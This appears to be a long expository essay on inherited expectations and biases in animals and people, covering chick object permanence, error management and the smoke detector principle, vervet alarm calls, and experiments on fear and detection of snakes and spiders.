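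The expectation that fruit comes in clumps could persist partly because it does little harm when it is wrong. Suppose that 20% of the trees in a forest bear fruit. If fruiting trees are clumped, the neighbour of one might have a 60% chance of bearing fruit too, so an animal that looks there first finds fruit three times as often as one that picks a tree at random. If fruiting trees are scattered at random, both animals succeed 20% of the time. The expectation would do harm only where fruiting trees are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

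The assumption that things come in clumps would probably suit a wider range of minds than any other discussed here. Food on the deep-sea floor can be extremely clumped, because a single dead whale feeds many animals for years. Words also come in clumps. The computational linguist Kenneth Church showed in 2000 that a name such as "Noriega" is rare in news stories overall, but a story that uses it once has roughly an even chance of using it again. A learner trained on text would therefore have good reason to expect clumps, even if it had never looked for food.

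### Solid and lasting objects

Infants under about eight months old usually don't search for a hidden toy, and the psychologist Jean Piaget concluded that they don't yet understand that it still exists. Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman tested this in 1985 without requiring infants to search. Five-month-olds watched a screen swing back and forth like a drawbridge until they lost interest. The researchers then put a box behind it. In one event, the screen stopped where it would hit the hidden box, and in the other it seemed to swing through it. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, as if they expected the box to be there and to be solid.

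Critics replied that the impossible event included the full swing the infants had already been watching, and that infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar. Even if the original interpretation is right, five-month-old infants have had time to learn a lot about how objects like boxes behave.

Researchers can control a chick's experience from hatching. A newly hatched chick imprints on the first conspicuous moving object it sees, following it and treating it as its mother. In 2011 Cinzia Chiandetti and Giorgio Vallortigara let chicks imprint on an object and then hid it behind one of two screens. The chicks chose a screen that was tall, wide or sloped enough to conceal the object over one that was not. They did so even if they had never been able to touch or peck the object, so they had not learned about solidity by bumping into it. *Mom's shadow* reports that chicks can also recognise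 a familiar solid shape from flat patterns of dots that look solid only when they move.

Justin Wood and colleagues ran the most demanding test in 2024. They raised chicks in chambers where objects on screens vanished behind one barrier and reappeared from behind another without crossing the gap. The chicks saw thousands of these events and no normal ones, but they still searched as though objects stay where they disappear, just like chicks that had seen only normal events. The assumption survived this contrary evidence, as one would expect of a fixed inherited prior.

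*Objects of consciousness* discusses whether the belief in lasting objects is an insight into reality or just a useful habit. The chick results show that an animal may hold this belief whether or not its surroundings support it, but they can't settle whether the belief is an insight or a habit.

The assumption matches the fact that solid things persist and don't pass through one another. This is as true in the deep sea as on land, although an animal in open water might meet few solid things and see most of its neighbours only as brief flashes. A learner could also pick up the rule from a text archive, because stories and instructions nearly always assume that a key left in a drawer is still there. But the texts themselves don't behave like solid objects, since the same sentence can be in a thousand places at once.

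### Newborn animals and neural networks

An assumption present at hatching could still have been learned, because the nervous system is active before then. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before an animal has seen anything. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) asked what a general-purpose learner could get from these waves. They used transformers, a type of neural network with fewer built-in assumptions about images than the networks usually compared with the brain.

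Researchers simulated 160,000 images of retinal waves, using settings based on recordings from chicks. Neural networks trained on these images learned to give similar internal codes to images that occurred within the same 300 milliseconds and different codes to images further apart in time. Before training, the networks grouped unfamiliar objects by colour. After training, they grouped them by shape, even though the training images contained no objects. Their early layers also responded to edges, and later layers drew on larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have similar features.

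Pandey and colleagues take this as support for the view that brains get their structure by adapting to experience rather than from genes that specify it. The experiment shows that such learning could be enough to produce these features. But genes help to produce the waves, so selection can act on what an animal learns from before birth. The training rule also treats images close together in time as alike, which already resembles a belief in lasting things. An animal could therefore inherit the waves and a way of learning from them without inheriting what it learns. The study did not test for the expectation that a hidden object stays put, which is very different from detecting edges and shapes.

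*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) similarly argues that depth perception comes from early visual experience and is not innate. It describes networks trained on images that changed in stages, as an infant's view does, and then tested on a simulated visual cliff, a sheet of glass over a drop that crawling infants tend to avoid. The networks matched the infants' behaviour, while one that received the stages in a shuffled order failed to judge depth accurately.

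Neural networks can learn to perceive depth from an infant's visual experience, but species whose young need this ability sooner may inherit it. When Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk introduced the visual cliff in 1960, they found that chicks less than a day old already avoided the drop. Chicks can walk within hours of hatching, so they have little time to learn about depth, whereas human infants have months before they can crawl.

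## Why the danger of predators favours false alarms

When one mistake harms an animal much more than another, natural selection can make the animal avoid the more harmful one. A vole that bolts from a harmless rustle loses some feeding time, but one that ignores a fox may be killed. We should therefore expect voles to flee far more often than a fox is present. They could do this without overestimating how common foxes are, because a vole might know that a fox is unlikely and still run.

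### How costs set the threshold

Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Each is the loss compared with making the right choice in the same situation. If the probability of danger is p, an animal that flees has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, and one that stays has an expected loss of p × M. Fleeing is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

p > F ÷ (F + M)

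The right-hand side is the response threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally harmful. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/101, or about 1%. An animal that estimates a 9% chance that a predator is near should then run, even though it is probably safe.

McKay and Efferson (2010) point out in *The Subtleties of Error Management* that the threshold for fleeing falls considerably even when a miss is only a little more harmful than a false alarm. It falls from 50% to 33% when a miss is twice as harmful, and to 9% when it is ten times as harmful. Doubling that ratio to 20 lowers the threshold only to 5%. These figures assume that the animal always takes the better option. With the random error McKay and Efferson use in their illustration, an animal facing a ratio of 10 would have to put the chance of a predator at about 16% before it fled at least nine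 times out of ten.

### The smoke detector principle

The American physician Randolph Nesse used the analogy of a smoke detector to explain why the body's defences, such as coughing, vomiting and panic, so often go off when nothing is wrong. People put up with a detector that reacts to burnt toast because a less sensitive one might miss a fire.

*The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) gives the example of a noise that might come from a lion. Fleeing uses 100 calories, and an attack loses the animal 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, it is worthwhile whenever the probability of a lion is above 100 ÷ 10,000, or 1%. Nesse divides by the loss from the attack alone because fleeing uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. An animal that wrongly stays loses 10,000 calories but saves the 100 it would have used to flee, so M is 9,900 and the formula above also gives 1%.

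Nesse's earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), gives an example in which fleeing uses 300 kilocalories and an attack does harm equivalent to losing 300,000. Fleeing is then worthwhile when the chance that a noise comes from a lion is above 1 in 1,000. For noises right at that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 flights are false alarms. The proportion is lower for louder noises. If a noise has a 20% chance of coming from a lion, for example, four in five flights are false alarms.

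The overall proportion of flights that are false alarms depends on how well the animal can tell dangerous noises from harmless ones. Nesse works through a case where predators tend to make louder noises, but some harmless noises are just as loud. The loudness of each kind follows a bell curve, and the two averages are two standard deviations apart. If 10% of noises come from predators and an attack is 1,000 times as harmful as a flight, an animal following the best policy flees from 99.96% of predators and 91% of harmless noises. About 89% of its flights are false alarms.

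If the animal's hearing were better, so that the averages were four standard deviations apart, false alarms would fall to 65% of flights, and the animal would flee from only about 21% of harmless noises. It would miss slightly more predators, 0.07% compared with 0.04%, because being a little less cautious would now save it many needless flights.

Nesse writes on his website that he could not at first believe his calculations. He had invented the figures for illustration and could find no measurements of how much signs of real danger overlap with harmless ones. The calculations show that most of an animal's alarms could be false even if its defences are well adjusted, but they can't be used to estimate how many false alarms any actual species has.

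Some defences also vary in strength. An animal can run a short or long distance, for example, and a person can be slightly or very anxious. In one of Nesse's illustrations, the loss from using a defence rises steadily with its strength, while the loss from harm it fails to prevent falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With his curves, a response three units weaker than the best one raises the total loss by about 70%, but one three units stronger raises it by only about 14%. An animal that can't judge the right strength exactly should therefore tend to overreact. The opposite holds for a defence that becomes dangerous at high levels, such as a fever that can cause seizures.

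There is some evidence that being too calm harms people. *Adaptive behavior can produce maladaptive anxiety due to individual differences in experience* describes anxiety as a way of regulating how easily defences are triggered. It cites studies in which people who were not very prone to anxiety survived less well than moderately anxious people, partly because they had more accidents in early adulthood. Calm people may also differ from others in other ways, so anxiety may not fully explain the result.

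### Error management theory

Psychologists have applied the same reasoning to human judgement. *The Paranoid Optimist* (Haselton and Nettle, 2006) develops *error management theory*, which Martie Haselton and David Buss proposed in 2000. The theory predicts that where one kind of error was consistently more harmful over evolutionary history, selection favoured a bias towards the less harmful kind. The same person may therefore be too fearful of danger in the grass and too hopeful about trying something that carries little risk and might bring a large benefit.

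Haselton and Nettle's main example is an object that could be a snake or a stick. One such object in ten is a snake, and moving away costs 1 unit. To find how strong the evidence must be, we can combine Bayes' rule with the threshold formula. The animal should move away when the likelihood ratio of snake to stick is above

(probability of a stick ÷ probability of a snake) × (F ÷ M)

If a miss does 1 unit of harm, the animal needs strong evidence before it moves away, because the sight must be at least 9 times as probable with a snake as with a stick. If a miss does 10 units of harm, this threshold falls to 0.9. (Haselton and Nettle give 0.82, which would be correct for a miss that did 11 units.) If a miss does 50 units, the threshold is 0.18, so the animal should move away even if the sight is about 5.5 times as probable with a stick. Since sticks are also nine times as common, the object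 is then about 50 times as likely to be a stick as a snake.

Haselton and Nettle call a decision rule unbiased if its threshold is a likelihood ratio of 1. McKay and Efferson object that this definition is right only when snakes and sticks are equally common. If there is one snake for every nine sticks, an animal that flees whenever the ratio is above 1 will flee from some objects that are nearly 90% likely to be sticks.

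### Biased actions and biased beliefs

McKay and Efferson's main criticism is that the theory is unclear about whether the bias is in what people do or in what they believe. Haselton and Nettle define adopting a belief as "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true", which covers both.

Suppose one vole believes there is a 2% chance of a fox nearby and flees when it puts the chance above 1%. Another vole with the same evidence believes there is a 67% chance and flees when it puts the chance above 50%. Both run, but if the correct probability is 2%, only the second vole has a biased belief.

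The two voles will also react alike to further evidence. The first vole's odds are 1 to 49 and its threshold for fleeing is 1 to 99, while the second vole's odds are about 2 to 1 and its threshold is 1 to 1. Each vole's odds are about twice its threshold. New evidence multiplies both voles' odds by the same amount, so evidence that is enough to stop one from fleeing will also stop the other. As long as the consequences of fleeing and staying don't change, an observer can't tell from when the voles flee which one has the distorted belief.

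McKay and Efferson show that there are infinitely many ways to produce the same behaviour. An animal might flee more because it thinks danger is more probable, because it thinks an attack would be worse, or because it is more confident that the two errors are not equally harmful. One of these beliefs can even push it towards fleeing less, as long as the others more than compensate.

To tell the voles apart, an experimenter could change how harmful each error is. If a miss and a false alarm were equally harmful, the right threshold would be 50% for both voles, so the first should stay and the second should still run. With people, the experimenter could offer an even bet that a fox is nearby. A person who believes the chance is 2% should refuse, since they would expect to lose 96p for every pound staked. A person who believes it is 67% should accept, expecting to gain 34p. The experimenter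 could also ask people to estimate the chance.

Behaviour and stated estimates don't always show how likely an animal or person thinks danger is. A vole that inherited a fixed threshold for fleeing may keep running even after the harm from false alarms or missed predators changes. People may give a high estimate of danger out of caution, especially if someone could blame them for a low one.

*The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) reports an experiment with 670 people that varied the costs of errors. Participants guessed whether a hidden state was red or blue. Red had a probability of one third, and each person received a private hint that was correct 60% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of red is 43% after a red hint and 25% after a blue one.

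In one condition, both errors cost 6 Swiss francs. This set the threshold at 50%, so a person who had only the hint should always have guessed blue. In the other, missing red cost 12 francs, which lowered the threshold to 33% and made red the better guess after a red hint. Participants guessed red 16.9% of the time in the first condition and 58.8% in the second, although the hints were equally informative in both. Wording that suggested an unseen agent, which the researchers hoped would activate an evolved bias, had no detectable effect.

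Even when both kinds of error lose the same amount of money, people's choices may not reveal what they believe. Wilke and Barrett's experiment on streaks paid participants the same for every correct guess, so a guess of "hit" suggests that they thought a hit at least as likely as a miss. It doesn't show that they expected a streak, because, as McKay and Efferson point out, the sequences were random and every way of guessing earned the same on average. A participant who knew this could have followed streaks without losing money. McKay and Efferson suggest telling people beforehand that a sequence contains exactly 50 hits and 50 misses. After two hits, the chance of a third would be 48/98, or 49%, so anyone who still bet on a streak would lose money.

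### Does selection distort beliefs?

McKay and Efferson agree that selection should favour biased action. They note that this already follows from expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, under which people should weigh outcomes by their probabilities. But they see no general reason for selection to favour biased beliefs, since an animal with accurate beliefs and a low threshold for acting avoids the more harmful error just as well.

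A distorted belief can also do harm when the animal uses it for a different decision. Suppose the two voles must decide whether to abandon their burrows. A vole loses 10 units if it leaves needlessly and 30 if it stays near a fox, so it should leave only if the chance of a fox is above 25%. The vole that correctly puts the chance at 2% stays, with an expected loss of 0.6 units, while the vole that believes 67% leaves, with an expected loss of 9.8. The second vole's belief helped it decide when to run but misleads it here, much as the value frog's colours helped it choose a pool for its eggs but not find larvae.

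The psychologist John Neuhoff found that people hear a sound that grows louder as moving faster than a matching sound that grows quieter. Haselton and Nettle regard this as error management, because it is better to be ready too early than too late. McKay and Efferson reply that it would be better still to estimate the arrival time correctly and get ready early. They think a biased estimate is useful only if something prevents an animal from forming an accurate one. For example, the brain circuits for accurate estimates might use too much energy.

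In *The evolution of error* (2013), Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues suggest what that obstacle could be. They accept that an animal could manage its errors with a "cautious-action policy", but argue that animals often can't keep track of the probabilities and consequences this requires. Biased beliefs might also be faster to form, use less energy or evolve more easily from existing parts of the brain. Selection may be unable to reach a better design if the steps towards it would reduce the number of offspring. They cite a model by Amos Bouskila and Daniel Blumstein in which animals can only roughly estimate predation risk. Animals that overestimate the risk within a certain range lose a little food but are less likely to be eaten.

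These arguments show that selection could favour biased beliefs, but most of them apply just as well to a simple cautious rule. An animal can follow "run from any rustle" quickly, with little mental effort and without estimating a probability. Johnson and colleagues also quote Kahneman and Tversky's conclusion that people are not Bayesian, but that doesn't show that people's errors tend towards caution. Someone who ignores base rates, for instance, will overestimate rare dangers but underestimate common ones.

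Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases* (2013), agree that a cognitive bias can be optimal, but find existing explanations of overconfidence inadequate. A bias may also be hard to detect. In the model of Efferson and colleagues, people who were biased towards one conclusion when they interpreted evidence often still moved towards the truth, although the bias kept them from getting arbitrarily close to it.

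In a very simple animal, there may be no difference between a biased belief and a biased action. If a signal from the ear only makes the legs move, "a high estimate of danger" and "a low threshold for fleeing" describe the same wiring. The difference matters once an animal uses one estimate for several decisions, as the voles did with their burrows, or can tell someone what the estimate is.

### When fleeing only postpones the danger

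An animal should sometimes flee less readily where predators are common than where they are rare, even though any given rustle is more likely to come from a predator. *The erroneous signals of detection theory* (Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues, 2017) shows that this can be true when the animal has to face the same danger again later.

In their model, an animal uses one unit of energy in each time step and gains two if it forages. It dies if it forages while a predator is present or if its reserves run out, and it can reproduce when its reserves reach 10 units. The researchers calculated that as the probability of a predator rose from 5% to 10% and then to 20%, the animal needed a stronger sign of danger before fleeing was worthwhile.

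A smaller version with invented figures shows why. Suppose the animal has 2 units and needs 3. It hears a rustle half the time when a predator is present and a fifth of the time when none is. If it flees, it drops to 1 unit and must eat at the next opportunity whether or not it hears a rustle, because missing another meal would starve it.

| After a rustle | Predator present 10% of the time | Predator present 50% of the time |
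|---|---|---|
| Probability that a predator is there | 22% | 71% |
| Chance of reproducing if it eats now | 78% | 29% |
| Chance of reproducing if it flees | 82% | 25% |

The animal should flee in the safer place and keep eating in the more dangerous one, even though a rustle there usually means a predator. If it fled in the dangerous place, it would have to survive two more meals instead of one, each with a 50% chance that a predator was present.

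The threshold formula still works, but the losses have changed. In the safer place, a needless flight reduces the animal's chance of reproducing from 100% to 82%, and a miss reduces it from 82% to zero, so the threshold is 18%. In the dangerous place, a needless flight reduces that chance by 75 percentage points and a miss by only 25, so the threshold is 75%.

This reversal happens only if fleeing uses up reserves, since otherwise the animal wouldn't need to take extra risks later. The danger also has to last, because an animal should hide if the danger will probably pass soon. When Trimmer and colleagues added a risk of death that the animal couldn't control, such as disease, the animal fled most readily at intermediate levels of predation and needed a stronger sign of danger where predators were very rare or very common.

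Some evidence from real animals fits the model. In one experiment that Trimmer and colleagues cite, cichlid fish that had lived with high risk reacted less strongly to alarm cues than those that had lived with low risk. Other studies of how animals divide their caution between safe and dangerous times have had mixed results.

Living in a group can also make jumpiness more harmful. If animals copy one another's reactions, one false alarm can send many of them running. *Avoiding costly mistakes in groups* simulates evolving individuals and finds that those in large groups should avoid strong initial biases, which would often set off such cascades.

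Trimmer and colleagues warn that researchers could misjudge the welfare of captive animals by assuming that the most fearful ones feel most at risk. If the model applies, animals that expect constant danger may react less to an ambiguous sign than animals that usually feel safe.

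## What predators left in human attention and belief

An animal fleeing a predator has to choose where to go, and the best choice depends on what is hunting it. Selection can therefore favour minds that group predators by how best to escape them. The best-known example is vervet monkeys, which give different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes.

Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler played recordings of these calls to wild vervets when no predator was near (*Monkey responses to three different alarm calls*, 1980). The monkeys ran up into trees when they heard a leopard alarm, looked up at an eagle alarm and looked down at a snake alarm. Each response suits its predator. Thin branches are a good refuge from a leopard but leave a monkey exposed to an eagle, and a python is much less dangerous once the monkeys know where it is.

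Infant vervets use alarm calls more broadly than adults do. They give the leopard call for many kinds of mammal, the eagle call for many kinds of bird and the snake call for things that look like snakes. They become more accurate with age and experience. They may inherit a rough division of dangers and then learn which animals in each group are worth an alarm.

An experiment with a drone supports this idea. West African green monkeys are close relatives of vervets, but they aren't known to call at birds of prey, according to Scientific American's *Monkey Cousins Use Similar Calls*. *Conserved alarm calls but rapid auditory learning in monkey responses* (Wegdell, Hammerschmidt and Fischer, 2019) reports that green monkeys called when a drone flew over them. These calls were clearly different from their calls for other predators, but very similar to the vervets' eagle alarm, which they had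 presumably never heard. After a single flight, the monkeys also associated the drone's noise with the drone, according to *We studied the vocal communication of monkeys using a drone*. The form of the call therefore seems to be largely inherited, while the monkeys quickly learn which sounds signal danger.

Vervet alarm calls match particular predators less closely than they first seemed to. In *Vervets revisited*, Price, Wadewitz and colleagues (2015) tested whether a statistical procedure could identify the cause of each call from its sound alone. It assigned 98.7% of 235 calls by females to the right predator. When the researchers added similar-sounding calls from fights within and between groups, accuracy fell to 71.4%. Some of this drop is unsurprising, because the procedure now had five causes to choose from instead of three. But females also gave the snake call during clashes with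 other groups, so it can't simply mean "snake". *Meaning attribution in the West African green monkey* reports that female green monkeys give similar chirps in response to snakes and leopards.

Listeners can use the situation to work out what a call means. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) played a male's bark to eight female vervets in South Africa. Males give this bark both to predators on the ground and during fights. Each female heard it once while her group was confronting its neighbours and once when all was quiet. The females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and scanning their surroundings during confrontations than when all was quiet. None ran for a tree in either situation. A monkey's calls are therefore an imperfect guide to its categories, since it may distinguish two dangers and still give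 the same call for both.

### Two theories about snakes

Human ancestors also lived among dangerous snakes for millions of years. The American anthropologist Lynne Isbell proposed in 2006 that the need to spot snakes helped shape the eyes and brains of primates. According to her *snake detection theory*, large constrictors exerted this pressure first, and venomous snakes later became especially important. A motionless snake is dangerous mainly at close range, so the main defence is to notice it in time.

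Isbell's theory predicts that people and other primates detect snakes unusually fast, even if they have never had a bad experience with one. It also predicts better vision in primates whose ancestors lived alongside venomous snakes for longer. Isbell pointed to lemurs, which generally have poorer vision than African and Asian monkeys and apes, and which live in Madagascar, where there are no dangerously venomous snakes. This is weak evidence, because lemurs differ from monkeys in many other ways, and many are active at night.

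In 2001, the psychologists Arne Öhman and Susan Mineka proposed that the brain has a *fear module*, a specialised system that responds selectively to dangers our ancestors faced. It works automatically, is hard to control by conscious thought, and has its own circuit centred on the amygdala. They built on Martin Seligman's theory of *preparedness*, which holds that people and other animals quickly learn to fear things that threatened their ancestors, and are slow to lose that fear. People should therefore learn to fear snakes more easily than flowers, and may stay afraid of a snake even after being told it is harmless.

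Isbell's theory explains why people spot snakes quickly, while the fear module explains why they learn to fear them quickly. Someone who spots snakes quickly but feels no fear would fit only Isbell's theory, and someone who learns to fear snakes quickly but is slow to find them would fit only the fear module.

Some of the best evidence for the fear module comes from experiments with monkeys. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories generally show little fear of snakes. In 1989, Michael Cook and Mineka showed such monkeys videotapes edited so that another monkey seemed frightened of either a toy snake or artificial flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snake but not the flowers. They had apparently inherited a tendency to learn to fear snakes easily, rather than the fear itself. In Bayesian terms, they acted as if their prior for "snakes are dangerous" was higher than for "flowers are dangerous",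 but not high enough to make them afraid without any evidence.

Some evidence also comes from the brain. *Are vipers prototypic fear-evoking snakes?* (Frynta, Elmi and colleagues, 2023) cites recordings from macaques in which some cells in the pulvinar, a region that helps to process what an animal sees, responded specifically to snakes. But the paper also describes studies in which snakes activated parts of the cortex involved in conscious thought and emotion, so the response doesn't seem to be wholly automatic.

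### Searching for snakes

In 2001, Öhman and two colleagues showed adults grids of four or nine photographs and asked whether they all belonged to the same category. The adults found a snake or spider among flowers and mushrooms faster than they found a flower or mushroom among snakes and spiders. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache reported in 2008 that children aged three to five also found snakes quickly, even among caterpillars.

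Comparisons of this kind can be hard to interpret. Someone looking for a flower among snakes may be slow because each snake holds their attention once they look at it, which doesn't show that snakes attract attention from elsewhere in the grid. People also respond quickly to some things that weren't dangers to their ancestors. Štolhoferová, Frynta and colleagues (2023), in *The bigger the threat, the longer the gaze?*, note that people find guns as fast as snakes or faster, and guns are too recent for selection to have shaped how people see them.

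Zsido, Hout and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search*, point out that most earlier experiments used no more than nine pictures at a time, and included a threat in at least half of the trials. They gave people a harder task, which they considered more like real life:

1. Each display had 32 objects scattered around the screen. Most of them were everyday things such as lamps and balloons.
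2. Each person looked for one kind of target throughout, such as snakes or rabbits.
3. The target appeared in 50% of the displays for some people and in only 10% for others.
4. After each of 300 displays, people reported whether they had seen the target.

People usually miss more targets when targets are rare. If snakes have priority in attention, rarity should matter less for snakes than for rabbits, but two experiments did not find this. In the first, with 115 people in Hungary, rarity reduced accuracy for both targets, and people took longer to find snakes than rabbits. In the second, with 109 people in New Mexico, people missed significantly more snakes than rabbits.

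The second experiment also included cockroaches, which are unpleasant but not very dangerous, and caterpillars, which look a little like snakes. People found snakes more slowly than cockroaches. Results for caterpillars and snakes did not differ significantly, so a snake's shape may partly explain why it was hard to find. The groups were small, though, with 11 to 16 people each.

These results count against the claim that snakes stand out in any scene, but they don't refute Isbell's theory. People in both experiments knew what they were looking for, whereas someone walking through grass is usually thinking about something else. A fairer test would measure how often people notice a snake they have no reason to expect.

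### Infants and the shape of a snake

Infants have had less time to learn about snakes. Bertels, de Heering and colleagues (2023), in *What determines the neural response to snakes in the infant brain?*, tested 22 infants aged 6 to 11 months. They showed the infants six animal pictures a second while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Every fifth picture was a snake in some sequences and a frog in others. If the brain treats snakes differently from the other animals, its activity should contain a rhythm that repeats 6 ÷ 5 = 1.2 times a second.

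The researchers compared activity at this frequency and its multiples with activity at neighbouring frequencies. Over the visual part of the brain, the signal was 1.78 times the background for snakes and 0.91 times for frogs, so there was no detectable response to frogs. Showing the pictures in colour instead of grey made little difference.

Bertels and colleagues had earlier found a larger response to snakes than to caterpillars, and they see these results as support for an inborn mechanism. The experiment shows that infants' brains separate snakes from other animals before they could have learned that snakes are dangerous. But all the snakes were coiled, which is a very unusual shape for an animal, and a rope shown after every four animals might produce a similar rhythm. The response was also stronger in older infants, although with so few infants this result was only just statistically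 significant. The increase could come from an inherited mechanism maturing or from the visual system learning to recognise shapes.

LoBue found that curved shapes alone can speed up detection, especially when people know there might be a snake or have just seen something frightening. But other experiments have found a stronger brain response to snakes than to worms, and others suggest that scales matter too. In one study that Frynta and colleagues describe, infants aged 7 to 15 months poked more at plastic cylinders with a pattern of snake scales than at plain ones or ones with geometric shapes.

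If the brain is responding to coils or scales, selection could still be the reason. An animal can benefit from a detector that reacts to a simple shape if that shape usually belongs to something dangerous. But the inherited category would then be broader than "snake", much like that of the infant vervets that call at snakelike objects, and the animal would have to learn to tell snakes from other things that look like them.

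### Which snakes frighten people

Somalis and Czechs fear much the same snakes, although many Somalis live among deadly ones and the only venomous snake most Czechs might meet is the adder, whose bite is rarely fatal. Frynta and colleagues asked 155 Somalis and 144 Czechs to rank photographs of 48 snakes by how frightening they were. The two groups' fear scores had a correlation of 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Both groups feared vipers most, with all 12 vipers in the Czechs' top quarter and 10 in the Somalis'. If fear came mainly from recent experience, the two groups should have feared different snakes.

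Both groups also wrongly ranked most of the cobras and mambas in the lower half, although these snakes can kill people too, and the Somalis put the black mamba last. Neither an inherited category of venomous snakes nor accurate knowledge of local dangers would explain this ranking.

The width of the snake's body in the photograph was the best predictor of fear, with a correlation of about 0.8 in each group. When the researchers controlled for body width, the agreement between Somalis and Czechs was no longer statistically significant. People seem to have used a rule close to "fear thick snakes". This rule works for vipers, but it wrongly flags harmless sand boas and misses dangerous mambas.

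*Why Are Some Snakes More Terrifying and What Is Behind the Fear?* (Frynta, Janovcová and colleagues, 2025) reports the same task with 32 snakes from the Americas and Australia, where the participants' ancestors had never lived. The participants were 216 Somalis and 167 Czechs, and the correlation between the groups was 0.81. Both groups ranked a rattlesnake as the most frightening. Large boas and pythons, which have no venom, also ranked high. Most of the Australian snakes ranked lower, although they are relatives of cobras and include some of the most venomous species in the world. The exceptions were the death adders, which are also relatives of cobras but look like vipers. Body width was again the best predictor of fear, and none of 15 measures of colour and pattern predicted it significantly.

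The researchers conclude that people inherit simple rules for judging unfamiliar snakes. That is plausible, since a thick snake tends to be heavy and can probably produce more venom. But someone with no inherited ideas about snakes might also assume that a thick animal is stronger than a thin one. Nearly all the participants were students, too, and may have seen similar pictures and films of rattlesnakes. People in two very different places use a similar rule, but their agreement doesn't show how they got it.

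People may also be sensitive to what a snake is doing. Štolhoferová and colleagues tracked the eyes of 71 Somalis and 71 Czechs as they viewed pairs of photographs, each pair showing one threatening and one relaxed snake. People made about 18 fixations, or pauses of the gaze, on the two snakes in each pair. On average, a threatening cobra drew nearly two more fixations than a relaxed one, but a threatening viper drew only about half a fixation more. Spreading its hood makes a cobra conspicuous, so selection on cobras may explain this attention as much as selection on people does.

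Czechs looked at threatening vipers for 0.3 seconds longer than at relaxed ones, while Somalis looked at both for about the same time. Experience may therefore affect people's attention even when they rank their fears similarly.

### Spiders, scorpions and crabs

Fear of spiders is common, but few spiders can seriously harm a person. One explanation is that the original danger came from scorpions, and that fear of them spread to spiders because the two look alike. Landová, Štolhoferová and colleagues looked for a link between the two fears in *Attentional, emotional, and behavioral response toward spiders, scorpions, crabs, and snakes* (2023). Participants had to find a target on a screen while ignoring a picture of an animal in the middle.

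People who were more afraid of spiders took longer to respond when the picture showed a spider or a crab, but not significantly longer when it showed a scorpion or a snake. People with little fear of spiders were slowest when the picture showed a snake or a scorpion. The kind of animal had no clear effect on how soon people first looked at the target, so the delay seems to have come after that first look.

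Landová and colleagues suggest that the people who feared spiders mistook crabs for them. If so, their fear followed visual likeness rather than danger, as we would expect if fear spreads to nearby animals in a person's similarity space. Crabs would have to be closer to spiders in that space than scorpions are, even though scorpions are much more closely related to spiders.

The lack of a link counts against the scorpion explanation, but not decisively. The experiment tested whether a present-day fear of spiders extends to scorpions, whereas the explanation requires fear to have spread from scorpions to spiders over many generations. Some researchers think disgust and a fear of disease explain the fear of spiders better than any history of dangerous bites.

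### Attention to animals and their eyes

Predators might have left people with an interest in animals generally. Joshua New, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby tested this in 2007 by asking people to spot the one change between two alternating photographs of a natural scene. A brief blank between the photographs made this surprisingly difficult. People noticed changes to animals and other people faster and more often than changes to plants, tools, buildings or vehicles.

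The comparison with vehicles matters because the participants had spent years watching for cars, which were far more likely to kill them than any wild animal. If attention depended only on learning what is dangerous, they should have noticed vehicles at least as readily as animals. New and his colleagues concluded that people have an inherited tendency to keep track of living things, which they called *animate monitoring*. The advantage for animals largely disappeared when they turned the photographs upside down. This kept the colours and contrast the same but made the animals harder to recognise, so simple visual features probably don't explain the effect.

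In 2016, Thomas Hagen and Bruno Laeng questioned whether the experiment's design had produced the advantage, since the animals and the objects had appeared in different scenes. The advantage also doesn't show that predators were the cause, because human ancestors had good reasons to watch prey and one another, and the experiment included harmless animals.

Hunted animals need to know whether a predator has seen them. Whitham, Karstadt and colleagues (2024), in *Predator gaze captures both human and chimpanzee attention*, showed 96 photographs of lions and impalas to 33 people and seven chimpanzees. Half of the animals faced the camera and half looked to the side. People and chimpanzees looked at lions' eyes more than at impalas' eyes, and looked at a lion's eyes most when it was facing them. Whether an impala faced the camera made no significant difference.

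The researchers also used a computer model to measure how much each part of a photograph stood out because of its brightness, colour or edges. The places people and chimpanzees looked at first stood out no more than places chosen at random. None of the chimpanzees had lived near wild lions, and five of the seven were born in captivity, so experience of lions can't easily explain their behaviour.

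Their interest might still have nothing to do with predators. A lion's eyes point forward, like those of people and chimpanzees, while an impala's are on the sides of its head, so a lion facing the camera looks more like a staring primate. Primates have good reasons to notice when another primate stares at them, and they could react to lions the same way. Photographs of owls, which have forward-facing eyes but don't hunt chimpanzees, would help to separate the two explanations.

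### Unseen agents and religious belief

Some scholars think that the danger of predators also helped to make people religious. The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued that a hiker does better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder, and that people see humanlike beings in nature for a similar reason. The psychologist Justin Barrett later proposed that people have a *hyperactive agency detection device*, a mental system that infers agents, or beings that act on purpose, from very little evidence. The argument has roughly four steps:

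1. For human ancestors, missing a predator or an enemy was usually worse than imagining one.
2. Selection therefore favoured people who readily believed that an agent was nearby.
3. These people often sensed agents that they couldn't find.
4. They explained their experiences by supposing that invisible agents, such as spirits and gods, exist.

The first step, the smoke detector reasoning, is plausible. The second doesn't follow from it, because a person can run from a rustle while believing it was probably the wind. The fourth step is also doubtful, because someone who mistakes the wind for a leopard has no obvious reason to conclude that the leopard was invisible. People usually correct their false alarms, as the hiker does on reaching the boulder.

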